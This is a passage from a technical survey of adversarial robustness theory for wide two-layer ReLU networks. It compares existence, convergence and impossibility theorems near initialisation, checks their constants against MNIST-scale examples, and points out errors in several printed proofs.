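The printed theorem differs from the derivation in three places. Its limit on ρ has n³ where the derivation gives n⁴, its width formula has a plus sign in the denominator where the proof has a minus, and its numerator contains an extra factor pλ₀. The minus sign must be right, since Wang, Shi and colleagues note that the required width increases with the perturbation. For n = 50,000, d = 784, p = 0.01 and λ₀ = 1, the corrected limit on ρ is about 10⁻³⁰, smaller than the 5 × 10⁻²⁶ from the printed version. The required width is about 2 × 10⁵⁴ even as ρ goes to zero.

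They also trained two-layer networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 5, for 70 passes through the data. At ρ = 0.04, the certified training error remained far from zero even with 80,000 neurons. At larger ρ, the networks did no better than guessing. Width alone did not help, which agrees with the theorem, but 0.04 is so far above 10⁻³⁰ that the experiment cannot show where the true limit lies. Certified error can also be high even when a network is robust, because the intervals overestimate what an attacker can do. Researchers usually start interval training with a tiny ρ and increase it gradually, which the theorem does not cover.

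*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) also gives a proof without a reference network. It assumes that each input consists of patches, one of which carries the signal, and tracks how the neurons respond to the signal and to the other patches. After an initial period of T₁ steps, the adversarial training loss at step t is at most of order 1/(η(t − T₁ + 1)), up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for every later step, including the last, but it requires a much more specific model of the data.

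### Cheaper training steps

In a network of width m, a training step on n inputs in d dimensions takes time of order mnd, which is prohibitively slow at the widths these theorems require. Gao, Qin and colleagues use the existence and regret theorems of Zhang and colleagues to analyse a faster training step. It updates only the active neurons, those whose input exceeds the threshold τ of the paper's shifted ReLU, and so saves time when few neurons are active. A search structure stores the weight vectors and finds the active neurons for a given input without checking every neuron.

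Each step then takes time of about m^(1−Θ(1/d))·nd, ignoring logarithms. This saves very little in high dimension. A search takes time of order m^(1−1/⌊d/2⌋), so with constants set to one and d = 784, the network would need about 10¹¹⁸ neurons for a search to take half as long as checking every neuron.

The time bound and the convergence theorem also use different thresholds. Convergence requires τ of order 1/m, while the count of active neurons uses τ = K/m^(3/5), where K is the paper's radius parameter. Typical starting values are of order 1/√m, so about half the neurons exceed a threshold of 1/m. With the larger threshold, the paper bounds the number of active neurons by

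2m · exp(−K²/(4m^(1/5))).

The bound on the number of active neurons is useful only if K² is large compared with m^(1/5). But the paper's convergence argument requires the linearisation error, K²/m^(1/10), to be below ε, which makes K² small compared with m^(1/5). At any width that meets this requirement, the bound exceeds m, the total number of neurons.

The step size also looks wrong. With output weights of size m^(−1/5), G² can be as large as m^(3/5), so keeping ηG²/2 below ε requires η to be of order ε/m^(3/5), but the stated step size is ε/m^(1/5). Using the smaller step and a W* whose neurons move by order m^(−4/5) should restore the regret bound with R²/ε² steps. These changes would not make the active neurons sparse, so the faster training step still lacks a convergence proof.

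## A theorem that no network very close to initialisation is robust

The convergence theorems guarantee a robust result only if a robust network exists near initialisation. Wang and colleagues prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks in a certain range of widths, every network within a constant radius C₀ of a standard random initialisation is easy to attack. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, an attacker needs only a single gradient step of length about 1/√d on the input. The proof builds on earlier results about untrained networks.

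### Why untrained networks are easy to attack

A random linear function f(x) = w·x, where w is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions and x has length 1, typically has an output of size about 1. Its gradient with respect to x is w, which has length about √d. Moving x along w, in the direction that shrinks the output, by slightly more than |w·x|/‖w‖ flips the output's sign. This distance is typically about 1/√d, or 0.036 at d = 784. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that no attack on this function can succeed with a much smaller perturbation, so 1/√d is essentially the smallest one could hope for.

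A random ReLU network has the same imbalance between output and gradient. In the 1/√m scaling, its output has a size of about 0.7. The gradient with respect to the input is

∇f(x) = Σ_r a_r · 1[w_r·x ≥ 0] · w_r.

About m/2 neurons are on, and each contributes a vector of length √d multiplied by ±1/√m. The sum of these vectors has length about √(d/2), which is about 20 when d = 784.

The network is not linear in x, however, so the gradient may change before the attacker has gone far enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, handle this with a short lemma. Take a step along the gradient that would change the output by η if f were linear. The actual change differs from η by at most

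|η| · max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where the maximum is over all δ no longer than the step. The attack therefore works if the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length over a distance of about 1/√d.

A rough count suggests that the gradient changes little over a step of length 1/√d. Such a step turns the input by about 1/√d radians, which switches a fraction 1/(π√d) of the neurons on or off, or 1.1% at d = 784. These neurons' contributions to the gradient also have random signs, so together they change it by only about 3, compared with its length of 20. This estimate assumes that the step's direction is independent of the weights. The gradient direction depends on them, so a proof must account for that dependence.

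Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They assume that each layer is much narrower than the one before it, and show that following the gradient for a distance of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the output at almost any given input. Some earlier explanations of adversarial examples relied on the geometry of the data and applied to every classifier, but this theorem relies on properties of the network, so it also applies to tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly. They also trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. For most of the 1,000 images tested, gradient descent on the input found an adversarial example within a few units, where each image had length 28.

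Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough to flip the output of a wide, random two-layer network. Their theorem for ReLU covers widths from about d·ln²d to exp(d^0.24). In their experiments on untrained networks, one step along the gradient flipped all 10,000 sampled outputs once both the width and the dimension exceeded 50. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the theorem to any constant depth. They also show that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with d can compute an almost constant function, whose output an attacker cannot flip.

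These results for wide networks are proved only up to a maximum width. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, call these limits "somewhat puzzling", since they might suggest that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones that generalise about equally well. The paper proves the same vulnerability with no upper limit on width and for a broad class of activations. Its proof only needs the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, whereas the earlier proofs establish near-linearity in every direction around x.

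Random convolutional networks are vulnerable too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves this with a geometric argument that is simplest for odd activations. With these, the output is positive on half of all rotated copies of the input and negative on the other half, and in high dimension almost every point lies within a short distance of any set that large. The argument proves that an adversarial example exists but gives no way to find it. Daniely and Mehalel find one with a single gradient step, for smooth activations and a constant number of layers.

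Bubeck and colleagues note that an attacker of a random two-layer ReLU network can use the fixed direction Σ_r a_r w_r for every input, instead of the gradient. The gradient at x is this sum taken over only the active neurons, about half of the total, so the two directions are about 45 degrees apart. A step in the fixed direction therefore has to be only about √2 times as long as a step along the gradient.

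*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2023) shows that if each one-step perturbation is given the label of the input it attacks, a linear classifier can separate the perturbations by label. This holds for random two-layer networks and for networks near initialisation. The shared direction may also explain this result, because an attacker moves against it for one label and along it for the other.

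### The theorem for networks near initialisation

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in their inputs. Wang and colleagues settle this for their lazy region, where no neuron of a two-layer ReLU network has moved by more than C₀/√m. Fix an input x of length 1 before drawing the weights, and let γ be the allowed failure probability. Theorem 3.1 requires a width in the range

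max{ d^2.4, C₃ ln(1/γ) } ≤ m ≤ C₄ exp(d^0.24).

Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, a gradient step of length C₂/‖∇f(x)‖ flips the sign of the output at x, for all networks in the region at once. The gradient has length of order √d, so the step has length O(1/√d). The constants C₀, C₂, C₃ and C₄ do not depend on m or d.

Even adversarial training therefore cannot produce a robust network as long as every neuron stays within C₀/√m of its initial weights. The theorem also covers some networks far from initialisation, because multiplying all the hidden weights of a ReLU network by the same positive number leaves every sign unchanged. Every positive multiple of a network in the region is therefore equally vulnerable. The theorem does not cover activations other than ReLU, and Bombari and colleagues conjecture that the symmetry of even activations may be essential to the robustness of their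 NTK models.

Corollary 3.2 extends the result from one input to a whole data distribution. If the network's outputs at x and x + δ have different signs, it misclassifies one of the two points whatever the label is, so x counts as a robust error. For each fixed input, the probability that at least one network in the region resists the attack is at most γ. The expected share of inputs where this happens is therefore also at most γ, and by Markov's inequality the share exceeds 10% with probability at most 10γ. So with probability at least 1 − 10γ over the random initialisation, every network in the region has a robust error of at least 0.9, for a perturbation size of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.001, that probability is at least 99%.

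The corollary holds for any distribution on the unit sphere that does not depend on the random weights. Wang and colleagues suggest it may refute the assumption behind Gao and colleagues' existence theorem.

### The three bounds in the proof

The proof follows the argument for untrained networks and checks how much the movement of the neurons can change each quantity. It first bounds the output:

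|f(x)| ≤ 2√(ln(2/γ)) + C₀.

The first term accounts for the output at initialisation, and the second is the largest change that weights within radius C₀ can cause. If the neurons could move further than order 1/√m, this bound would grow with the width and the proof would fail.

The gradient must remain long:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ √d/4.

It starts with a length of about √(d/2). Moving the weights of the active neurons changes it by at most C₀. The neurons that switch on or off have a separate effect, because each adds or removes a whole vector of length about √d/√m. As in the earlier counts, only neurons whose starting value w_r·x is within C₀/√m of zero can switch. With probability at least 1 − γ, their number is at most

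C₀√m + √(m ln(1/γ)/2).

For a million neurons, C₀ = 1 and γ = 0.01, this is about 2,500.

Whether a neuron can switch depends on the part of w_r that points along x. The rest of w_r is independent of that part, so the vectors of the switching neurons point in random directions and mostly cancel. If k neurons switch, the gradient changes by about √(kd/m), which is 1.4 in the example with d = 784, while the gradient itself has length 20.

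This step has a small gap because the printed proof treats the choice of switched neurons as independent of their vectors. Training can depend on all the starting weights, so it could switch exactly those neurons whose vectors point the same way. Choosing the worst subset of the k neurons adds a further change of about 0.4k/√m, which is 1 in the example and stays bounded as the network widens, so the gradient still has length of order √d. A later part of the proof bounds the sum over every small set of neurons, which would also close the gap.

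Finally, the gradient must not change much while the attacker moves the input by up to C₁/√d, for a constant C₁. Here both the input and the weights have moved, and either movement can switch neurons. Wang and colleagues first bound the change for one fixed perturbation. They then extend the bound to all perturbations by means of a fine net, as in the earlier proofs that the real and linearised networks agree. Their final bound is

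9 (C₁ d² ln²(md) √(ln d / d))^(1/4) + 15 d ln(md)/√m + 327 C₀ d^(1/4),

for C₀ ≥ 1, except that the last term then has C₀² in place of C₀. At widths within the allowed range, all three terms grow more slowly than √d, so for large enough d the gradient is nearly constant over the whole step.

The lemma of Bubeck and colleagues then implies that an attacker can lower a positive output at almost the rate given by the gradient at x. The output is at most a constant and the gradient has length of order √d, so a step of length O(1/√d) is enough to make the output negative.

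The constant hidden in O(1/√d) grows with C₀. The output can be as large as about C₀, so the attacker may need a step of about C₀/√(d/2). For C₀ = 10 and d = 784, this is about 0.5, half the length of the input. The lower bound on the gradient also decreases by C₀ and becomes vacuous as C₀ approaches √(d/2), which is about 20 for MNIST images. The theorem treats C₀ as fixed while d grows, so neither effect appears in its statement.

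### Which widths qualify

Wang and colleagues leave C₃ and C₄ unspecified and give no numerical example. The following figures come from setting these constants to one.

| Input dimension d | Smallest width, d^2.4 | Largest width, exp(d^0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 9 million | 140 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 230 million | 960 |
| 150,528 (colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels) | 3 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁷ |
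| 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²⁰ |

For the first three dimensions, the lower bound on width exceeds the upper bound, so no width qualifies. The bounds meet at a width of about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ when d is near 3 million, roughly the number of values in a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Different constants would move this point. For MNIST images, C₄ would have to exceed about 60,000 for any width to qualify.

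The numbers printed in the proof make the requirement even stricter. With d = 784, ten million neurons and C₀ = C₁ = 1, the bound on the change of the gradient is about 2,500, over a hundred times the gradient's length of about √(d/2). At the minimum width of d^2.4, the bound drops below √(d/2) only once d exceeds about 10¹⁹, so the proof as printed gives no guarantee for inputs of any realistic dimension.

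Much of this probably comes from the method of proof. The ceiling exists because the net of perturbations must become finer as the network widens, which puts ln(md) into the first term of the bound. That term is small compared with √d only if ln m is below about d^(1/4). Bubeck and colleagues mention a modified proof for untrained networks that allows any exponent below 1/2 in place of 0.24. If that modification also worked near initialisation, an exponent of 0.49 would raise the ceiling at d = 784 to about 2 × 10¹¹ neurons, well above the floor of 9 million.

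Montanari and Wu's proof places no upper limit on width, but it does not carry over directly to trained networks. It repeatedly uses the fact that, once a few projections of a Gaussian weight matrix are known, the rest of the matrix is still Gaussian. Weights that a training algorithm has adjusted need not have this property.

### Experiments on two digits

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, using 12,665 for training and 2,115 for testing. They resized the images to dimensions from 25 to 784 and used two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights.

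In the first experiments, they trained networks of 10³, 10⁴ and 10⁵ neurons in the ordinary way, but stopped if any neuron had moved by more than C₀/√m, with values of C₀ from 10 to 40. Every network misclassified fewer than 1% of the unaltered test images. For each test image, they looked for the smallest gradient step that flipped the prediction. As the theorem predicts, the gradient grew roughly like √d, and the required perturbation shrank like 1/√d relative to the image. The perturbation was larger for larger C₀.

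However, the constants were not small. In a run with images of length 1, d = 784, C₀ = 10 and 10⁵ neurons, the smallest successful step was typically about 0.045 times the gradient. The theory predicts a multiplier of order 1/d, and 0.045 is about 35/d.

The second set used adversarial training with PGD. After each update, Wang and colleagues projected every neuron back to within a distance V of its start. With 1,000 neurons and V = 10/√m, the networks withstood the attack until the perturbation size reached about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-sized images. Robust test accuracy then fell sharply, reaching zero slightly above this size.

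With the constants set to one, a width of 1,000 is below the theorem's minimum width and above its maximum at every dimension tested. The vulnerability therefore extends well beyond the theorem's conditions, at least on this task. The smallest images add little to this evidence. At d = 25, a perturbation of size 5/√d has length 1, so the attacker can erase the image, which no network of this kind could withstand.

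Wang and colleagues also fixed d = 784 and the perturbation size at 0.2, and varied the width and V. Robust accuracy was close to zero for small V, but the networks withstood the PGD attack completely once V exceeded about 25/√m. This threshold scaled as 1/√m as the width changed, which supports the radius R = V√m as the relevant measure of distance. They conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. The apparent robustness at larger V is less certain than the failures at small V, since a stronger attack than PGD might succeed.

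At a width of 1,000, the boundary V = 25/√m is 0.79, while each neuron's starting vector has length about 28. The robust networks were therefore within about 3% of their starting weights. But 57% of the neurons start with a value within 0.79 of zero on a given input and could switch, so the linearised network may not be accurate at this distance. Even at V = 10/√m, a quarter of the neurons could switch. Testing the same radii in a clearly lazy regime would require much wider networks.

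The boundary at R = 25 is also close to √784 = 28, which is roughly the radius at which the lower bound on the gradient becomes vacuous. Wang and colleagues varied V at only one value of d, so their experiment cannot show whether the radius needed for robustness grows like √d or stays constant.

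## Whether the positive and negative theorems conflict

The existence theorem of Gao and colleagues assumes that the kernel's function space contains a robust classifier (their Assumption 5.2). Wang and colleagues suggest that their negative theorem may show that this assumption is incorrect. They acknowledge that the two papers have different settings, but call the differences "potentially unimportant". In 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cited the negative theorem for the broader claim that the lazy regime is "insufficient to explain robustness", and used this to motivate studying networks that learn new features.

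The positive and negative theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the network computes before training and how far its weights may move.

### The theorems side by side

| | Gao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Some network within radius R is robust | Some network within radius R is robust | Every network within radius R is easy to attack |
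| Activation | Smooth, with bounded slope | ReLU, with biases | ReLU |
| Starting hidden weights | Standard Gaussian, in mirrored pairs | Gaussian with variance 1/m | Standard Gaussian |
| Output weights | ±1/√m | ±m^(−1/3) | ±1/√m |
| Size of starting output | Exactly 0 | About m^(−1/3) | About 0.7 |
| Length of starting input gradient | Exactly 0 | About m^(−1/3)·√(d/2) | About √(d/2) |
| Radius R | Finite; depends on the data, the perturbation sets and ε | poly((n/ε)^(1/γ)) | A constant C₀ |
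| Perturbation size | Any, if differently labelled sets do not touch | Any ρ below δ/2 | Order 1/√d |
| Width | At least order R⁴/ε² | At least poly(d, (n/ε)^(1/γ)) | From d^2.4 to exp(d^0.24), up to constants |
| Inputs covered | All perturbation sets of the training points | All perturbation sets of the training points | Any input chosen independently of the weights |

Of these differences, only the starting function and the radius could prevent a conflict. The negative theorem applies to training points as well as new inputs. Its perturbations, of size 1/√d, are also small: 0.036 at d = 784, less than the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues treat as realistic. Their existence theorem also uses ReLU, so a difference in activation could not reconcile the theorems.

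### What the network computes before training

The negative theorem depends on the random input gradient that a standard network has before training. This gradient has length √(d/2), or about 20 at d = 784. In a very wide ReLU network, moving the weights within radius R can change the gradient at a given input by at most about 0.82R, which is the sum of two effects. The half of the neurons that are on can contribute R/2 if they all move in the direction that changes the gradient most. Neurons that start close enough to zero to switch on or off can contribute about R/π if only those that add most to the change are switched. A small R therefore leaves most of the random gradient in place.

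With mirrored initialisation, the output starts at zero for every input, so the input gradient also starts at zero. After training, the gradient is at most about 0.82R in any dimension. The lower bound on the gradient therefore cannot be used, and a small example shows that the negative theorem is false for this initialisation.

Take a ReLU network with mirrored pairs and an input x₁ of length 1. In each pair, move the neuron with the positive output weight by c·x₁/√m and its twin by −c·x₁/√m, for some c > 0. If both started at w, their combined contribution to the output at an input x is

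[σ(w·x + t) − σ(w·x − t)]/√m, where t = c(x₁·x)/√m.

Since ReLU never decreases, this contribution is either zero or has the same sign as x₁·x. In a wide network every input activates at least one neuron, so the output has the sign of x₁·x. An attacker who starts at x₁ and stays on the unit sphere must move √2 ≈ 1.41 to reach an input where the output is zero. The argument works for any positive radius c.

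At c = 2, the output is close to x₁·x. Suppose the training set consists of x₁ with label +1 and −x₁ with label −1. For ρ = 0.2, the output stays within about 0.02 of the correct label on both perturbation sets, so the adversarial loss is about 0.02 in any dimension. With standard initialisation, the negative theorem implies that every network within the same radius of 2 fails at x₁. For d = 10 million, an attacker would typically need to move x₁ by only about a thousandth. The activation, output weights and radius are the same in both cases, as is the starting distribution of each neuron on its own, so the different outcomes come from the pairing.

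Starting from zero does not make every trained network robust. The NTK models of Bombari and colleagues also start from zero, yet with tanh they stayed sensitive at large widths. The radius R also still has a minimum. If two perturbation sets with different labels are δ − 2ρ apart, the output must change from +1 to −1 across that gap, which requires a slope of at least 2/(δ − 2ρ). For a wide ReLU network, R must then be at least about 2.4/(δ − 2ρ). This minimum does not depend on the dimension, and it is 2.2 when δ = 1.225 and ρ = 0.05.

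Zhang and colleagues' small output weights have a similar effect to mirrored pairs, which they do not use. Their starting gradient has length m^(−1/3)·√(d/2), which is about 0.2 for a million neurons at d = 784 and goes to zero as the width grows. They note that output weights of ±m^(−c) would also work in place of ±m^(−1/3), as long as c is at most 1/3 and stays above some fixed positive number.

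The excluded value c = 0 is the standard scaling. A ReLU network with hidden weights of variance 1/m and output weights of ±1 computes the same function as one with hidden weights of variance 1 and output weights of ±1/√m. The existence proof therefore excludes the scaling to which the negative theorem applies.

We can also convert one radius into the other by multiplying the network of Zhang and colleagues by m^(1/3). This does not change the sign of any output and, apart from the biases, produces a standard network. A radius of R in their scaling becomes R·m^(1/3) in the scaling of Wang and colleagues, so with a million neurons, R = 1 corresponds to a radius of 100. For large m, the two theorems therefore describe neighbourhoods of very different sizes.

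### How far the weights must move from a standard start

The following heuristic argument estimates how large R must be before robustness becomes possible with standard initialisation. It assumes a very wide ReLU network, and none of the papers gives this estimate.

At d = 784, the starting gradient has length 20. An attacker with ρ = 0.2 who moves the input against the gradient lowers the starting function by about 20 × 0.2 = 4. A more careful calculation gives 3.7, because about 6% of the neurons switch on or off along the way, which weakens the gradient slightly. If the correct label is +1, training has to raise the output at the attacked input by about 4, give or take the starting output of about 0.7. Moving the weights within radius R changes any output by at most R, so R must be at least about 4. Only half of the neurons are on at a given input, so the achievable change is closer to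 R/2 and the minimum R is closer to 8.

In general, the minimum radius grows like ρ√d. It is therefore constant for perturbations of order 1/√d, which agrees with the negative theorem, but grows with the dimension when ρ is fixed. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 150,528, and even at ρ = 0.05 the radius would have to be at least 14, or 27 if we count only the neurons that are on.

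At ρ = 0.05 and d = 784, however, the same calculation gives only 1 to 2. A network needs about that much movement just to fit labels of ±1, so here the starting function adds little to the movement required.

A low adversarial loss is harder to achieve than a correct sign. The sign can stay correct under attack if training makes the output at x very large. But if the output has to stay near 1 throughout the perturbation set, a large margin does not help, and training must cancel the random slope almost completely. The learned part of the network has a slope of at most 0.82R, so R must be at least about 0.86√d, provided that ρ√d is much larger than the permitted error. At d = 784, this is about 24.

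These figures are consistent with the threshold of about 25 that Wang and colleagues measured at this d and ρ. They also fit the robustness up to ρ = 0.18 at R = 10, since a correct sign at that ρ requires R of about 7. The match between 24 and 25 may be a coincidence, because the experiments measured accuracy, to which the weaker requirement applies, and used networks too narrow for the linear calculation to be reliable.

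None of this prevents robust networks from existing near a standard initialisation. For a fixed dimension, the function a very wide network computes at initialisation behaves like a draw from a fixed distribution of continuous functions. Some finite list of continuous functions contains a close approximation to each of 99% of these draws. If the kernel is universal, then for each function on the list, the kernel's function space contains a close approximation to the difference between a robust classifier and that function. A network can reproduce this approximation within a finite radius of its initialisation. The largest of these radii does not depend on the width, so the sampling argument of Gao and colleagues should still work, with a larger R than for mirrored initialisation.

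The smallest sufficient radius is unknown. Even with tighter estimates, the construction of Zhang and colleagues brings R only somewhat below 10⁴⁰ in the earlier CIFAR-10-sized example, while the lower estimates above are in the tens. These lower estimates are based on one or two inputs at a time, so they leave out any extra movement needed to satisfy all the training points at once.

### Assumption 5.2

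Assumption 5.2 concerns a fixed space of functions and does not involve random weights, width or a radius. A theorem about networks within a constant radius of initialisation could refute it only by contradicting the existence theorem that follows from it. That would require the existence theorem to guarantee a robust network within the same radius of the same kind of initialisation, but it only guarantees one within some finite radius of a mirrored initialisation.

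The assumption is provable in some cases, for example for any activation with a universal kernel, or for the quadratic ReLU with a constant coordinate appended to every input. When it fails, as it can for tanh, the cause is the activation's symmetry, not random gradients.

A more plausible objection is that the radius may be enormous when the assumption holds, as Gao and colleagues concede. The negative theorem also implies that, with standard initialisation and fixed ρ, the radius cannot stay constant as the dimension grows.

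### The lazy regime

The claim in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* depends on what "lazy" means. Wang and colleagues use a lazy region of constant radius C₀. Chizat and colleagues had earlier defined "lazy" as staying close to the linearised network, which allows any fixed radius if the network is wide enough.

The linearisation error in the standard scaling is of order R²/√m. For example, if the constant is one, a network with R = 25 stays within 0.1 of its linearised version once it has about 40 million neurons. Each neuron then moves at most 0.004 from its starting vector, which has length 28. Such a network would be lazy in the older sense, and its radius of 25 meets the minimum requirements estimated above for ρ = 0.2.

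Chizat and colleagues produce lazy training by starting the network's output near zero and multiplying it by a large factor. This also makes the random starting function small compared with what the network learns. The negative theorem therefore need not apply to the laziest models.

The theorem gives a lower bound on how far the weights of a standard two-layer ReLU network of suitable width must move from initialisation for the network to become robust. Any explanation of this robustness by lazy training needs either a radius larger than a constant or a way to suppress the network's function at initialisation. The theorem leaves open whether the networks that people train robustly in practice are lazy, which is an empirical question.

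### Published attempts at a reconciliation

No direct reply to Wang and colleagues appears to have been published. The closest work came a few months earlier, when Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) compared linearised networks with and without the starting function in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*. They assumed Gaussian inputs, a quadratic target, the activation σ(z) = z² and unlimited training data, with the width growing in proportion to the input dimension. They measured non-robustness by the average squared length of the input gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target.

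They state in Theorem 6.2 that including the starting function leaves the test error unchanged but increases non-robustness by exactly the starting function's own non-robustness. They conclude that a badly scaled initialisation can make lazy models less robust, and they ask how large the initialisation should be. The cause they identify is the same as in the comparison above.

However, the theorem cannot be right as stated. When the width is at least the input dimension, the test error tends to zero under the paper's own formula. Both linearised models then converge to the target, and their gradients do too, because all these functions are quadratic. The non-robustness of both models must therefore tend to 1, with no extra term. For this activation, the linearised network can represent the starting function, so training on unlimited data can cancel it completely. The extra term would be correct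 if training left the starting function in place, but then the test error would also rise.

The qualitative conclusion is still reasonable when the weights can move only a short distance. The estimate for standard ReLU networks describes this case, where R is too small to cancel the random slope.

Li and Telgarsky raise a different objection, that Gao and colleagues' analysis cannot handle perturbations of constant size as the width increases. This objection does not match the existence theorem, in which neither the perturbation sets nor R depends on the width.

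A full reconciliation would have to determine how the required radius changes as the dimension grows. The most recent kernel analysis, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proves its guarantees for a fixed dimension and lists the case in which the dimension grows with the number of training points as an open problem.

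## Reaching the best possible robust test error near initialisation

The theorems so far concern robustness on the training points. For new data, Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training of a wide two-layer ReLU network near its initialisation can come within any ε of the lowest robust test loss that any function achieves. The proof again compares the trained network with a reference network near initialisation, but this reference network approximates the best predictor for the data distribution instead of fitting the training set.

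### Why the reference network may have a high loss

Suppose inputs x in the unit ball and labels y = ±1 come from some distribution. The robust test loss of a function f is

L_test(f) = E[ max { ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x′))) : x′ in B(x) } ],

where the average is over fresh pairs (x, y). The perturbation sets B(x) can be almost any closed sets inside the unit ball, as long as a tiny change in x cannot suddenly enlarge B(x).

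The lowest possible value of L_test may be far above zero. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, no function has a loss below 0.325, even without an attacker. Overlapping perturbation sets have a similar effect without label noise. If there are only two inputs, equally likely and with opposite labels, and their perturbation sets share a point, the attacker can always move either input to that point, so every function has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and a robust error of at least 50%.

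The existence theorems exclude such cases. Gao and colleagues assume that differently labelled perturbation sets do not touch, and Zhang and colleagues assume a positive separation γ. If the classes overlap, a large enough sample will violate both assumptions. A bound relative to an arbitrary reference network Z is still informative in these cases, because Z can have a loss near the best possible value, however large that value is.

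Fitting the training set would also make the radius R too large. The bound on new data grows like R/√n, but R in the sum-of-caps construction grows like a high power of n. The reference network of Li and Telgarsky depends on the distribution and ε, so its radius stays fixed as n grows.

### From the best function to a nearby network

The best predictor may be discontinuous, but networks compute continuous functions. Lemma 3.4 shows that continuous functions can still come arbitrarily close to the lowest robust test loss.

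The best classifier labels some inputs +1 throughout their perturbation sets and others −1 throughout theirs. The perturbation sets of the two groups cannot overlap, because the classifier gives each point only one label. After we discard inputs of small total probability, the remaining perturbation sets fill two disjoint closed regions, so a continuous function can equal +1 on one and −1 on the other. For the logistic loss, the proof writes the loss as an integral of weighted classification errors over all thresholds, builds one such function for each threshold on a fine grid, and stacks these functions.

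This argument does not limit how steep the continuous function is. The next step uses the universal approximation theorem of Ji, Telgarsky and Xian to obtain an infinitely wide network. The radius R is the largest displacement of any neuron in that network. It is finite for every ε but can be enormous, as in the kernel argument.

The finite network is

f(x) = (s/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x),

with standard Gaussian hidden weights, random signs a_r and an adjustable output scale s. (The paper calls this scale ρ and the perturbation size τ.) To provide biases, every input gets an extra constant coordinate that the attacker cannot change. Sampling m neurons from the infinite network gives the reference weights Z, in which no neuron moves further than about R/(s√m). Up to logarithms, the linearised network at Z differs from the target by at most

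6sd + 20R√d/m^(1/4)

at every input. The first term bounds the random starting output and the second is the sampling error. A small s is therefore needed to suppress the starting function.

### From training data to new data

A regret argument like the earlier one bounds the lowest robust training loss reached in terms of the robust training loss of Z (Lemma 4.6). The bound can be refined for the logistic loss because its gradient norm is at most s times the loss, so the penalty for a finite step size η becomes a factor of 2/(2 − ηs²) multiplying the loss of Z.

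The harder part is to show that training loss and test loss are close for every linearised network within the radius. Li and Telgarsky bound the Rademacher complexity of this class of networks, which measures how well its functions can match random signs assigned to the n training points. Without an attacker, the complexity is at most R/√n. To account for an attacker, they split the worst-case output at a training point into the output at the unaltered input and the change that the attack causes.

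The second part is small if the attack barely changes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Lemma A.9 bounds that change by s times

√(2ρ) + (32ρ ln(n/p)/m)^(1/4) + √2·ρ,

where p is the allowed failure probability. The paper describes the dependence on the perturbation size as ρ^(1/4) at worst, but this term matters only when ρ is below about 8 ln(n/p)/m. For ρ = 0.05, a million neurons, n = 50,000 and p = 0.01, the three terms are 0.32, 0.07 and 0.07, so √ρ is the relevant rate.

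The proof then covers the ball of allowed weights with a fine grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to the number of weights, which brings the width into the bound. Up to constants and logarithms, Lemma 4.4 gives

gap between training and test loss ≤ R(d + √(ρm))/√n.

Two steps of the printed proof omit factors of the dimension d. The grid count uses m weights, but the network has md. The count of neurons an attack can switch includes only those with |w·x| ≤ ρ, but an attacker can shift w·x by ρ‖w‖, which is about ρ√d. Correcting both steps multiplies √(ρm) by about d^(3/4). The limits for large n at a fixed dimension do not change.

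The bound is uninformative at ordinary sample sizes because it far exceeds 0.69, the loss of a network that always outputs zero. With R = 10, d = 784 and n = 50,000, the term Rd/√n is 35, and the lemma multiplies it by 77 and a logarithmic factor.

### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 4.1 combines these steps. Training stops as soon as the weights have moved a total distance of more than 2R/s, or after t steps if that never happens. It returns the weights with the lowest robust training loss along the way. If ηs² is at most 1, then with high probability the returned network W satisfies

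L_test(W) ≤ (2/(2 − ηs²))·L_test(Z) + Õ( R²/(s²ηt) + R(d + √(ρm))/√n + R^(4/3)·d^(1/3)/(s^(1/3)·m^(1/6)) ),

where L_test(Z) refers to the linearised network and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The three error terms come from finite training time, finite data and linearisation.

The optimisation bound still holds with the stopping rule. If the weights leave the ball of radius 2R/s, they are further from Z than they were at the start, so the regret bound holds without the term for finite training time.

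Corollary 4.2 gives parameter choices for which the test loss is within order ε of the lowest possible value. The last column sets constants, logarithms and powers of d to one.

| Quantity | Condition | Value for R = 10, ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale s | order ε | 0.1 |
| Step size η | order 1/ε | 10 |
| Training steps t | at least R²/ε² | 10⁴ |
| Width m | at least R⁸/(ε⁶s²) | 10¹⁶ |
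| Training examples n | at least max(1, ρm)·R²/ε² | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

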